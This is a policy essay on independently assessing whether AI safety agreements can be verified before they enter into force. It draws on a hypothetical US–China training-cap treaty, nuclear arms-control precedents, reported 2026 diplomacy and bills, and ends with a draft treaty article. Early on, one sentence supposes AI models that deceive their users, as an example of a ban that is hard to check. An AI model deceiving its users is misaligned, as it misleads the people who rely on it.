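# Independent verification of compliance with AI safety agreements before they take effect

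## Verification, ratification and entry into force: what has to be checked, and when

An AI safety agreement is a promise by states or companies to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence. Its value to each party depends on whether the others keep it, but a party can sign without knowing whether it would find out if they didn't. Governments faced the same problem in arms control, and some began to assess whether they could detect cheating before a treaty bound them. A pre-entry assessment applies this practice to an AI agreement by judging, before the agreement takes effect, how well anyone could monitor and verify compliance. The assessor is the body that makes this judgement, and entry into force is the moment when the agreement becomes legally binding.

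In a hypothetical treaty, referred to here as the training-cap example, the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above 10^27 FLOP and that each will declare all its large data centres to the other. Training is the stage at which developers build a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Engineers measure the processing this requires, called compute, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training runs on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings with the power and cooling the chips need. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 10^27 FLOP takes about 29 million chip-days, which is 100,000 chips running for about 290 days or 300,000 for a little over three months.

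Much of the thinking about how to check AI agreements begins with compute, because so much hardware is hard to hide. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives its scientists' views and not the UN's, bases its case for compute mostly on physical facts. The compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Anyone with access can count chips and measure what they do. Chips are also much harder to copy than data and algorithms, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The board considers present techniques for examining a model's inner workings too weak to prove anything about them to another party, so a cap on compute is far easier to check than a ban on, for example, models that deceive their users.

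### The life of an agreement

Negotiators first agree on a text. A leader or minister usually then signs it, which closes the text and signals intent. Under most treaties, signature does not yet bind the state to the terms, but the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Domestic approval comes next. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on the important ones. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally telling the others that it consents to be bound. Entry into force may follow at once or after a long wait, depending on the text. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot bind anyone until 44 named states ratify it, and it is still not in force. Implementation, with its declarations, instruments and inspections, is the last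 stage and the only one in which the limits restrict what states do.

An assessor can step in at several points on the path to entry into force. The later it reports, the more evidence it has, but the less anyone can do about its findings.

During negotiation, almost all the terms can still be changed. If the assessor of the training-cap example finds that "large data centre" is too vague to check, or that inspectors would get two days' access when they need ten, the negotiators can go back and ask for better terms. But the assessor is judging a draft, and a clause it approves may later be changed or removed. After signature it can judge the final text, though any repair then means reopening the deal with the other government. The main safeguard left is a legislature's power to refuse consent or attach conditions. For example, it may bar the president from completing ratification until the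 assessor has reported. Lawyers call this a condition precedent, something that must happen before an agreement, or a consent to it, takes effect. Once every party has ratified, an unfavourable report can stop the treaty from taking effect only if the treaty itself makes entry into force depend on the report. After entry into force, the remedies are complaint, suspension and withdrawal.

A sensible rule would require two reports: an early opinion on the draft, while its wording can still change, and a final opinion on the signed text before ratification.

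Many international commitments skip most of these stages. A joint statement by two presidents needs no ratification and never enters into force in the legal sense. For such commitments, the only time to assess anything is before the leaders announce them.

### Could anyone detect a breach?

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification is using that information, with other evidence, to judge whether the party is complying. The compliance judgement is the conclusion, and governments usually make it rather than analysts, because it depends on what the text means and on what a state is willing to allege in public. In the training-cap example, monitoring produces a satellite photograph of a new building with heavy power lines and cooling plant. During verification, analysts estimate that the building could hold 200,000 chips and find no declaration that covers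 it. The US government then makes the compliance judgement, deciding that the building counts as a "large data centre" under the treaty and that China has broken its terms.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use "verifiability" for the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. The word covers several questions that are easy to run together:

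- Could anyone detect a breach in principle, given good instruments and generous access?
- Could the agencies that exist today detect it with the instruments and access they have or are about to get?
- Is the other side complying now?

Before an agreement takes effect, assessors can judge whether violations would be detectable, both in principle and with present means, but not whether the other side is complying, because the obligations do not yet apply. A state's record under older agreements may suggest how likely it is to cheat, but it is little help in judging whether anyone would notice.

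The nuclear test ban shows how widely assessments of verification can differ. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors monitors for explosions. Kathleen Bailey, a critic of the treaty, argued in 1999 that the network could not reliably detect tests below one kiloton, and that a state could hide a test of several kilotons by muffling it. Christopher Paine, who supported the treaty, pointed to a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site in August 1997. The sensors located it at sea and helped to show that it was an earthquake, and an explosion of the same magnitude would have had a yield of less than 100 tons. This is evidence that the network is sensitive, though nobody was trying to conceal the tremor. Bailey and Paine both accepted that the network could detect some tests, but they disagreed about how small and how well disguised a test it could detect. An assessor of an AI agreement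 also has to specify how small and how well disguised a violation the checks could detect.

Harack and colleagues think that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware. Rules on what goes on inside data centres would require purpose-built verification devices in the buildings, and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run computations without exposing each other's secrets. States can't verify such rules yet, but the researchers believe they could within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, which makes their conclusion more credible, but they analysed only designs, and a working trial could still prove them wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found experts split over whether checks built into AI hardware could work between rival states, with some estimating that it would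 take two years and tens of millions of dollars and others considering it impossible.

### Why states want the answer first

If American companies stop at 10^27 FLOP while a Chinese laboratory secretly continues to 10^28, the United States loses ground and gains nothing in return. Beijing can reason the same way about American laboratories. Harack and colleagues say that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether it can be verified.

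Some rough arithmetic shows when it would. Let B be the benefit of mutual restraint, L the loss from a breach that goes unnoticed, q the chance that the other side cheats and d the chance of detecting it in time. If a breach caught in time costs nothing, joining pays when

(1 − q)B > q(1 − d)L.

If L is ten times B, a state that puts the chance of cheating at 20 per cent needs more than a 60 per cent chance of timely detection, and a state that puts it at 50 per cent needs more than 90 per cent. If a state puts the chance of cheating at 5 per cent, the agreement is worth joining even with no chance of detection. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out deterrence, since the chance of cheating (q) should fall as the chance of detection (d) rises. But the example explains why people who agree on every technical fact can disagree about whether weak verification makes an agreement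 not worth joining. They differ on how likely the other side is to cheat and how much an unnoticed breach would hurt.

A state can leave an agreement if verification proves inadequate, but leaving is harder than not joining in the first place. Treaties commonly require months of notice. The state has to explain its withdrawal, perhaps by disclosing intelligence it would rather keep secret, and allies may blame it for the agreement's collapse. By then its companies have rearranged their plans around the limit, and its officials have careers tied to the agreement.

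There are reasonable arguments against waiting for verification before bringing an agreement into force. Hostile officials can block any agreement by demanding proof, because no assessor will ever report certainty. Verification also tends to improve once an agreement exists, since few governments will pay to equip data centres with monitoring devices for a treaty that may never exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects checks built into chips to take a few years to spread, and proposes starting with simpler tools such as self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify. These objections are mostly stronger against a rule that requires perfect verification on the first day than against one that requires an honest account of what the agencies could and could not detect, and leaves the decision to ministers and legislators.

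### Judging access that does not yet exist

The hardest part of the assessor's job is judging the value of inspectors' access before anyone has had it. Inspectors may enter a foreign data centre because a treaty gives them the right, and that right normally begins when the treaty enters into force.

Before an agreement takes effect, a government can use its national technical means, which are its own ways of watching another state from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The first US–Soviet agreements on strategic arms, in 1972, relied on these means, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately hide things from them. Photographs from space gave a good count of missile launchers but could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. Similarly, a satellite can identify a very large data centre by its size, power supply and cooling,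 but images cannot show whether its chips are being used for a forbidden training run or to answer customers' questions. Inspections are mainly meant to fill that gap, but the assessor cannot yet try them.

In place of a real inspection, the assessor can rehearse the procedures in a data centre at home, ask the other government for a demonstration visit, or study how comparable inspections have gone elsewhere. All of these tend to make the method look more effective than it is. Staff at home cooperate, and a host shows visitors the site it wants them to see. The other government also has a reason to refuse a visit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a facility's location or capacity can reveal other strategic information, and before entry into force the host would get no binding commitment in return for disclosing them. An honest verdict is therefore usually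 conditional, for example that the agencies could detect a training run above the cap if inspectors get the access the agreement provides for, but probably could not if they get half of it.

### Independent of whom?

People often call for an "independent" assessment without saying what the assessor should be independent of. The weakest requirement is independence from the negotiators, who have spent years on a deal and will tend to think well of it. An intelligence agency or another ministry can meet this requirement. Even this is not standard, since a US statute requires the State Department, which commonly negotiates arms control agreements, to report to Congress on how far the country can verify them.

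Independence from the government as a whole requires more. A legislature's audit office or a national academy of sciences could do the work with staff cleared to see secrets, though the government would still control which secrets they saw. In theory, both sides could believe a body independent of all the parties, such as an international secretariat or a panel of scientists whom neither state appoints alone. But neither Washington nor Beijing would show such a body what its satellites can resolve, so it could judge inspections and instruments far better than the chance of finding a secret site. The body would also have to be created. The UN Scientific Advisory Board treats the difficulty of finding an auditor whom every party trusts as a reason to prefer checks built into hardware.

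A verifier that is more independent of the government therefore tends to have less access to the evidence. For the training-cap example, a reasonable compromise is for each side to use a security-cleared national body outside its negotiating ministry, with a joint technical panel to check whatever does not depend on intelligence sources.

### US–China commitments after Shenzhen

The real agreements between the US and China are much more limited than the imaginary one. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. At the White House in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026),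 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), welcomed further exchanges but maintained that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but such an exchange would not limit either side.

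Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two Xinhua accounts of the meeting differ, though neither mentions weapons. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but the only agreement it reports between the two sides is on an action plan for the relationship in general. The Chinese-language *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) adds that Trump called for closer cooperation in agriculture, energy and super intelligence.

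The American version came a day later and went further. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, his wording shifted from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", a much narrower commitment. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or a person must confirm each strike, and found no official answer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

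Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A deal between two governments need not be "globalist", so the two statements may be compatible, but opposing "anything to control or stifle" AI would rule out most limits worth verifying.

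Neither the United States nor China has announced any verification. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, and Centrum.cz found no published rules or means of checking them. The closest thing to a check with a date in Washington applies to companies, not China. Signatories of the voluntary White House Accord are to hire external auditors by the end of December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

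The military promise would also be hard to verify. Harack and colleagues single out detailed rules for AI-enabled devices in weapons as an area with severe political obstacles. They are most hopeful about data centres, but neither government has announced a limit on those. The guardrails are unwritten, so there is still time to ask for an assessment before anyone drafts a clause. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in the United States, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026).

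## Writing the requirement into treaties and national law

Ministers can promise an assessment and drop it if the findings look awkward, so legislators who want one usually write it into law. A law can require officials to report how far the country could verify compliance with an agreement. It can go further and require the head of government to certify that monitoring will work before the agreement takes effect, or delay that date by a fixed period while legislators study the evidence. The strongest form is a condition precedent in the agreement itself, which prevents it from taking effect until the checks are ready. Most past examples are American, because a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which lets a doubtful minority demand something in return for its votes.

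### A report on how far an agreement can be verified

Congress created the weakest of these duties in 1977. Under section 2577 of Title 22 of the US Code, the secretary of state must report to Congress "the degree to which the components" of any concluded arms control, non-proliferation or disarmament agreement "can be verified". Because the duty applies to components, the secretary can assess each one differently. In the training-cap example, the secretary might report that the United States could verify the declaration of large data centres fairly well but the 10^27 FLOP limit rather badly.

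The secretary must also assume that the other side could use every means of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its standard practices to make verification harder. For example, if the training-cap treaty does not prohibit splitting a run between sites, the secretary must assume that China might divide 300,000 chips among three ordinary-looking buildings. The same applies to building underground if the treaty does not prohibit it. Negotiators therefore have a good reason to ban particular kinds of concealment in the text.

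Read literally, however, the assumption does not require the secretary to suppose that a cheating government would also use the concealment methods the treaty forbids. A cautious assessor would suppose both, because a government willing to train a secret model above the cap is unlikely to keep a promise not to hide the building.

The reporting duty covers drafts as well as finished agreements. Since 1999, the chairman or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee has been able to request an assessment of a proposal the United States has made to or received from another country. The minority party can therefore get an assessment while negotiators can still change the wording, if it knows the proposal exists. Once an agreement is in force, the secretary must also report any significant decline in the United States' ability to verify it.

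A negative answer has no legal effect. The president can still sign the agreement, and the Senate can still consent to it. The statute requires a "timely" report but sets no specific deadline, and it does not define how verifiable an agreement must be. Until 1999 its stated aim was to ensure that agreements could be "adequately verified", but Congress struck out "adequately" that year, and the secretary now reports a degree of verifiability without having to state whether it is enough. In July 2010 the State Department sent Congress such a report on New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and concluded that the treaty was effectively verifiable. Senators who disagreed had to argue from other evidence.

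### Whether the statute covers AI

The reporting duty is useful to AI policy only if an AI safety agreement counts as "arms control, nonproliferation, and disarmament". The Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which includes section 2577, defines arms control and disarmament as the limitation, control or reduction of "armed forces and armaments of all kinds" under international agreement. A cap on commercial training runs does not obviously fit this definition, because most of the companies it would restrain sell software to businesses, and their models are not armaments.

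Lawyers could still argue for including it. "Of all kinds" is broad, and a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in another country's computer networks has an obvious military use. Congress also added the word "nonproliferation" in 1994, which governments have long used for controls on civilian technology that could help someone make a weapon. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, check civilian fuel at nuclear power stations. A training cap whose stated purposes included preventing AI-designed biological weapons would therefore have a stronger case for inclusion than one concerned only with humans losing control of AI.

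A neighbouring section, enacted in 1989, mentions possible treaties on "nuclear, conventional, chemical, and space weapons". That list would be weak evidence for an opponent arguing that Congress had only weapons in mind, because it leaves out biological weapons, which the United States had already given up by treaty in 1975.

The understanding reached in Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, raises the opposite difficulty. It plainly concerns the armed forces, but it has no published text, and the State Department could deny that an oral understanding is an agreement the United States has "concluded". Courts seldom intervene in such disputes, so the department's lawyers would probably decide both questions, on behalf of the officials who would have to write the report if the statute applied. Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute to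 cover any agreement, legally binding or not, that limits how a party develops, trains or uses AI.

### A certification by the president

When the US Senate (2010) consented to New START on 22 December 2010, it attached fourteen conditions that bound the president. The second required him to certify, before the treaty took effect and every year afterwards, that US national technical means, together with the treaty's verification activities, were "sufficient to ensure effective monitoring of Russian compliance". He also had to certify that they would give timely warning of any Russian preparation to break out of the treaty's limits.

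This is much stricter than requiring a report, because the president has to answer yes or no in his own name before the treaty takes effect. If he can't certify, he can't bring the treaty into force without breaking the terms of the Senate's consent. In practice he is unlikely to refuse, because he has signed the treaty and spent months asking senators to support it. The condition also gave nobody else the job of checking his answer. Each later certification had to come with a report on how the agencies would use their collection and analysis to monitor Russia. The first, which was the only one Barack Obama had to make before the treaty bound the United States, did not need a report and could be a bare assertion.

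The committee's version, the US Senate's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*, contains the same monitoring condition word for word but has only ten conditions. The full Senate added four more, on modernising missiles and bombers, tactical nuclear weapons, funding for two weapons facilities, and missile defence. So the senators whose votes were in doubt bargained over weapons programmes and left the monitoring condition unchanged.

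The intelligence agencies had already made the underlying judgement in mid-2010 in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of joint assessment they produce. It remains classified, and the public knows of it mainly through senators who read it. Dianne Feinstein, the Democratic chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, concluded that the agencies could monitor the treaty effectively. But Christopher Bond, the Republican vice-chairman, told the Senate that the United States could not reliably verify the central limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. One of his reasons was that the treaty allowed only ten warhead-counting inspections a year, which he estimated would sample just 2 or 3 per cent of the Russian force. Since the treaty let Russia put any number of warheads on a given missile, inspectors could learn little about other missiles from a correct count on one.

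Obama certified that monitoring was "effective" a few days before the treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, without publishing how large a breach the agencies might miss. Bond's arithmetic shows what such a certificate can leave out. It does not show that monitoring would have failed, because inspectors chose the sites at short notice, and a country that cheats on a large scale risks being exposed at every inspection, as well as by satellites or informants.

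A certificate can also go out of date. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, which removed one source of evidence for the certification. The two sides kept exchanging data and notifications under the treaty until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. A month earlier, the State Department had told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026.

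A senator could apply this device to the training-cap example by copying condition 2 almost unchanged, replacing warheads with training runs. It would be sensible to ask for more information with the first certificate, starting with the size of the largest training run the agencies think they might miss.

### A review period that delays an agreement's effect

A president can avoid the Senate's conditions by not calling the agreement a treaty. Presidents make most US international agreements without a two-thirds vote, and some important ones are only political commitments, with no force in international law. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, as a political commitment. Congress had expected to be bypassed, so it gave itself a role in advance by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015,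 by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House.

Under the act, the president had five days to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran, together with a verification assessment by the secretary of state. The secretary had to judge how far the United States could verify Iranian compliance and whether the safeguards were adequate. The secretary also had to assess whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would do most of the checking, had the "funding, manpower, and authority" for the task and enough access to suspicious sites. Congress repeated the concealment assumption from section 2577 almost exactly. But the older statute requires only an assessment of how far an agreement can be verified. The Iran act improved on it by also covering the inspectors' own capacity, and an AI law should do the same.

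While Congress reviewed the deal, the president could not lift any sanctions imposed by statute. The review period was 30 days, or 60 if the text arrived during the summer. Obama sent it on 19 July, and the 60 days ran until 17 September. He included a favourable assessment from John Kerry, the secretary of state, who had led the negotiations.

A negative assessment would not have stopped the deal. Congress would have had to pass a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto, and overriding him would have taken two thirds of both chambers. With all 100 senators voting, 34 could have saved the deal by upholding a veto, the same number that can defeat a treaty. The resolution never reached Obama because on 10 September only 58 senators voted to end debate on it, two short of the 60 needed, and the review period ran out a week later. Lawmakers had little choice about this weakness. The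 Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by a vote that bypasses the president, so a review law can easily delay an agreement but can rarely stop one.

The assessment also did not cover the IAEA's separate, confidential arrangements with Iran for investigating its past work, including at a military site called Parchin. The administration told Congress that it did not have copies, and the House voted 245 to 186 that Obama had failed to hand over everything the act required. Assessors of an AI agreement may face the same obstacle, because the detailed rules for entering a data centre are likely to be in a technical annex or a private arrangement between the inspectors and the host. A requirement to assess "the agreement" should cover those documents by name.

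The most useful part of the act for AI is its definition of an agreement, which applied "regardless of the form it takes" and whether or not the commitment was legally binding. A similar law on AI would cover a joint statement by two presidents, which would otherwise need no domestic approval. Congress would also need something to withhold during the review. With Iran this was sanctions relief, and with China it might be chips, if the president offered to loosen export controls in return for a cap on training. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties in Congress to tighten those controls in the year-end defence bill. If the United States offered only its own restraint, Congress could delay when the cap took effect for American companies, but it would have no comparable concession to withhold from Beijing.

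### Conditions in the agreement's own text

Domestic law can bind only one side. A certificate from the US president does not establish whether China could catch an American laboratory breaking the cap, and China has the same reason as the US to want to know. A condition in the agreement applies to both sides, though both have to accept it.

The best-known example is in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Article IV creates a verification system that includes a worldwide network of sensors and a right to on-site inspections. When the treaty enters into force, that system "shall be capable of meeting the verification requirements of this Treaty". The signatories set up a commission to build the network and run it provisionally until then. Most of the 321 planned monitoring stations and 16 planned laboratories now exist, and the network detected all six nuclear tests that North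 Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has still not entered into force, so the network shows that governments can be willing to pay for verification before an agreement takes effect.

As a legal condition, however, Article IV is weak. Article XIV, which governs entry into force, does not mention readiness. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it, whether or not the sensors are ready. Article IV names no assessor and sets no consequence if the system isn't ready, and the parties could not formally meet to discuss the problem until the treaty had already bound them. Article IV therefore amounts to a promise to be ready. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

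The US Senate had to decide on the treaty before an independent body had reported on whether compliance could be verified. Bill Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999, when approval needed 67. Senators had about two weeks' notice of the vote, and most of the sensor network had not yet been built. Ten days before the vote, The Washington Post reported that the CIA no longer thought it could monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Many senators worried more about whether the United States could maintain its warheads without testing them, but supporters also had no authoritative assessment with which to answer the CIA's doubts.

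The National Academy of Sciences published a review of the test ban treaty in 2002. Its panel included former weapons scientists and had access to classified material. The panel concluded that the full monitoring network could detect tests far below one kiloton across most of the northern hemisphere if a state didn't try to hide them. A state that did try could not be confident of hiding a test above one or two kilotons. These findings partly settled the argument between Kathleen Bailey and Christopher Paine. Bailey was right that some small, muffled tests could escape detection, but her claim that a state could hide a test of several kilotons looked doubtful. A second review in 2012 found that monitoring had improved substantially. Both reviews came too late to influence the Senate's vote, and the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. An earlier pact, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, waited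 from 1974 to 1990 for the Senate's consent while the two sides improved its verification. A treaty can therefore survive a long delay, but a rejection is harder to undo.

The Iran deal was not a binding treaty, but its text came closer to a true condition precedent. The deal was adopted on 18 October 2015, but most sanctions would end only on "Implementation Day", which could not arrive until the IAEA reported that Iran had taken certain steps. Iran had to reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, ship most of its enriched uranium abroad, remove the core of a reactor at Arak, and complete the arrangements for IAEA monitoring. The agency reported on 16 January 2016 that Iran had done all this, and the United States and the European Union lifted those sanctions the same day.

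Here an outside body had to confirm particular facts, and a negative answer had an automatic consequence. But the IAEA was judging Iran's preparations and did not have to certify that its own inspectors would catch a secret site. Kerry remained responsible for that wider question. The arrangement also depended on one side acting first and the other giving something in return. In the training-cap example, both sides give up the same thing at the same time, so the condition would have to delay the cap itself.

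### Officials marking their own agreement

In almost all these cases, the person who judged whether compliance could be verified wanted the agreement to go ahead. The State Department helped to negotiate New START and then assessed it. Obama signed the treaty and certified it. Kerry spent much of two years negotiating with Iran and then reported on whether he could verify the result. All three judgements were favourable and may have been correct, but they are weak evidence because the people who made them could hardly have concluded otherwise.

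Defenders of the practice reply that nobody else could do the job, because governments will not share their intelligence with outsiders. An independent panel without that intelligence may be less biased, but it could overestimate the chance of detection because it does not know how often the satellites are pointed elsewhere, or underestimate it because it does not know about a source inside a ministry.

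The reply justifies including intelligence officers in the assessment, but not giving negotiators the last word. The agencies that hold the intelligence are not the ones that draft treaties, and in 1999 the CIA's doubts were plainly unwelcome to the president it served. The National Academies' panels also show that outsiders can work with secret material if the government clears them. But people with access to the same intelligence can still disagree, as Feinstein and Bond did over New START, partly because they differed on how much undetected cheating the country could tolerate. A good requirement would make the assessor report what the agencies could and could not detect, including any dissent. Elected politicians would then have to decide openly how much undetected cheating to tolerate.

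The intelligence agencies might first estimate what they could detect without inspections. A body with security clearance that took no part in the negotiations would review that estimate and the inspection procedures, and send its findings to Congress without needing the negotiators' approval. The president would then decide whether to certify, and could still overrule the reviewers, but everyone voting would have the reviewers' findings.

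### AI bills and treaty drafts

Members of Congress have begun to write about verification of AI agreements, mostly as something to research or negotiate. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee released its draft of the State Department's budget for the 2027 financial year. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026), the draft supports an initiative to develop "verification frameworks related to advanced AI development by foreign adversaries", leading to "verification approaches for potential international agreements". This work would leave officials far better placed to judge a treaty, but the quoted wording does not require anyone to judge one. It also covers only AI development by adversaries, whereas China would agree to a training cap only if it could check American data centres too.

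The same draft would require the State Department to report within 180 days on China's AI development, including its progress towards systems that can do research and improve themselves without people. The budget for 2026 had already given the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory, $10 million to evaluate leading Chinese models and estimate how far they trail American ones. An assessor would need both studies, although neither measures verifiability. Warning time, the interval between detecting a violation and the violator gaining what the agreement was meant to prevent, depends heavily on how advanced the violator was when it began to cheat.

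The initiative is not yet law. The House passed the bill, H.R. 8595, on 15 July 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels. Congress could still pass the bill, fold it into a larger package or extend the stopgap. The Star quoted the April draft, and neither chamber has to keep that wording. If the bill is not enacted before the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

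In September, Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, both from California, proposed a bill that would instruct the administration to negotiate binding safeguards with China covering model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and the verification of compliance, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. The talks would focus on loss of human control over AI, on AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on major cyber dangers. The bill would also authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to work with outside experts on developing common standards for testing and verification. Liccardo argued that this technical work must begin before political leaders meet.

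IANS's account of the bill mentions no assessment before an agreement takes effect, but one could be added with a one-sentence amendment. The bill already requires the State and Commerce departments to update Congress every month on the negotiations. The amendment could require those updates to include an opinion on whether the United States could verify each clause under negotiation. Congress would then get the early assessment that section 2577 provides only on request, and perhaps not for AI at all.

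Two other bills are less relevant here. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the law. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that their bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements against it. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations", but that section concerns the regulation of AI developers inside the United States, and the draft does not provide for checking a treaty.

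The midterm elections in November changed the prospects for all these proposals. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and report that voters cared about AI. An amendment to section 2577 can pass the House with a simple majority, but would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A treaty would need 67 senators if all of them voted, so even a united Democratic party would need eleven Republicans. Skeptical senators would then have the same power to demand a certification as they had in 2010.

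Outside Congress, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, have drafted a full agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that Washington and Beijing lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. The published version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), would count research as dangerous if it threatened the agreement's verifiability. A method for training powerful models on scattered consumer hardware would presumably qualify, since inspectors who watch large data centres would not see it. Section 2577 requires the secretary of state only to report a decline in the ability to verify, whereas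 this agreement would ban research that caused one, including some that may have good uses.

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but accept that advances in AI could weaken it. They are assessing their own draft, so outsiders should check their claim, just as they should check Kerry's. Their warning is easier to accept because it counts against their own proposal. If the methods for training AI change between signature and ratification, a favourable assessment may be obsolete before the agreement takes effect. Any requirement should therefore give the assessment an expiry date.

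Another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In its preamble, the parties recognise that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". This is the right principle, but a preamble is a poor place for a requirement because governments would probably not treat it as binding. When the US Senate approved New START, it insisted on recording that the preamble imposed no legal obligation. To make anyone wait for an assessment, the drafters would have to put the requirement in the articles, preferably in the one on entry into force.

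The United States and China may already have a diplomatic channel for starting this work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. It made the proposal after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. Officials could use the dialogue to agree on how an assessment would work without first agreeing on what to limit.

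### A model clause, drafted by the author

The clause below is for the training-cap example. Unlike the test-ban treaty, it makes entry into force depend on the assessment. It gives each side its own assessor because neither will show the other its intelligence. It also requires assessors to consider forbidden concealment, in addition to the permitted concealment that section 2577 covers.

A hostile assessor could use a clause of this kind to obstruct the treaty by reporting that nothing is verifiable or by never reporting at all. The clause therefore lets the body that approves the treaty (the US Senate or the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress) proceed without a favourable report if it publishes its reasons. International law allows a treaty to impose duties before it enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, provisions on how a treaty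 enters into force apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text, and the parties may agree to apply other articles provisionally. Provisional application would let inspectors into a few data centres before the cap begins.

> **Article X: Assessment before entry into force**
>
> 1. Within 60 days of signature, each Party shall appoint an assessor that took no part in negotiating this Agreement, and shall give it the intelligence it needs. The Parties shall jointly appoint a technical panel to examine the inspection procedures.
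>
> 2. Each assessor shall report to the body that approves this Agreement under its Party's law. For each obligation, it shall state whether its Party could detect a significant violation by the other Party in time to respond, using (a) its present means and (b) the access this Agreement provides. It shall assume that the other Party may use any method of concealment, including those this Agreement prohibits.
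>
> 3. From signature, the Parties shall provisionally apply the articles on declarations, and each Party shall admit the technical panel to at least three declared facilities for trials. The assessors shall consider the panel's findings.
>
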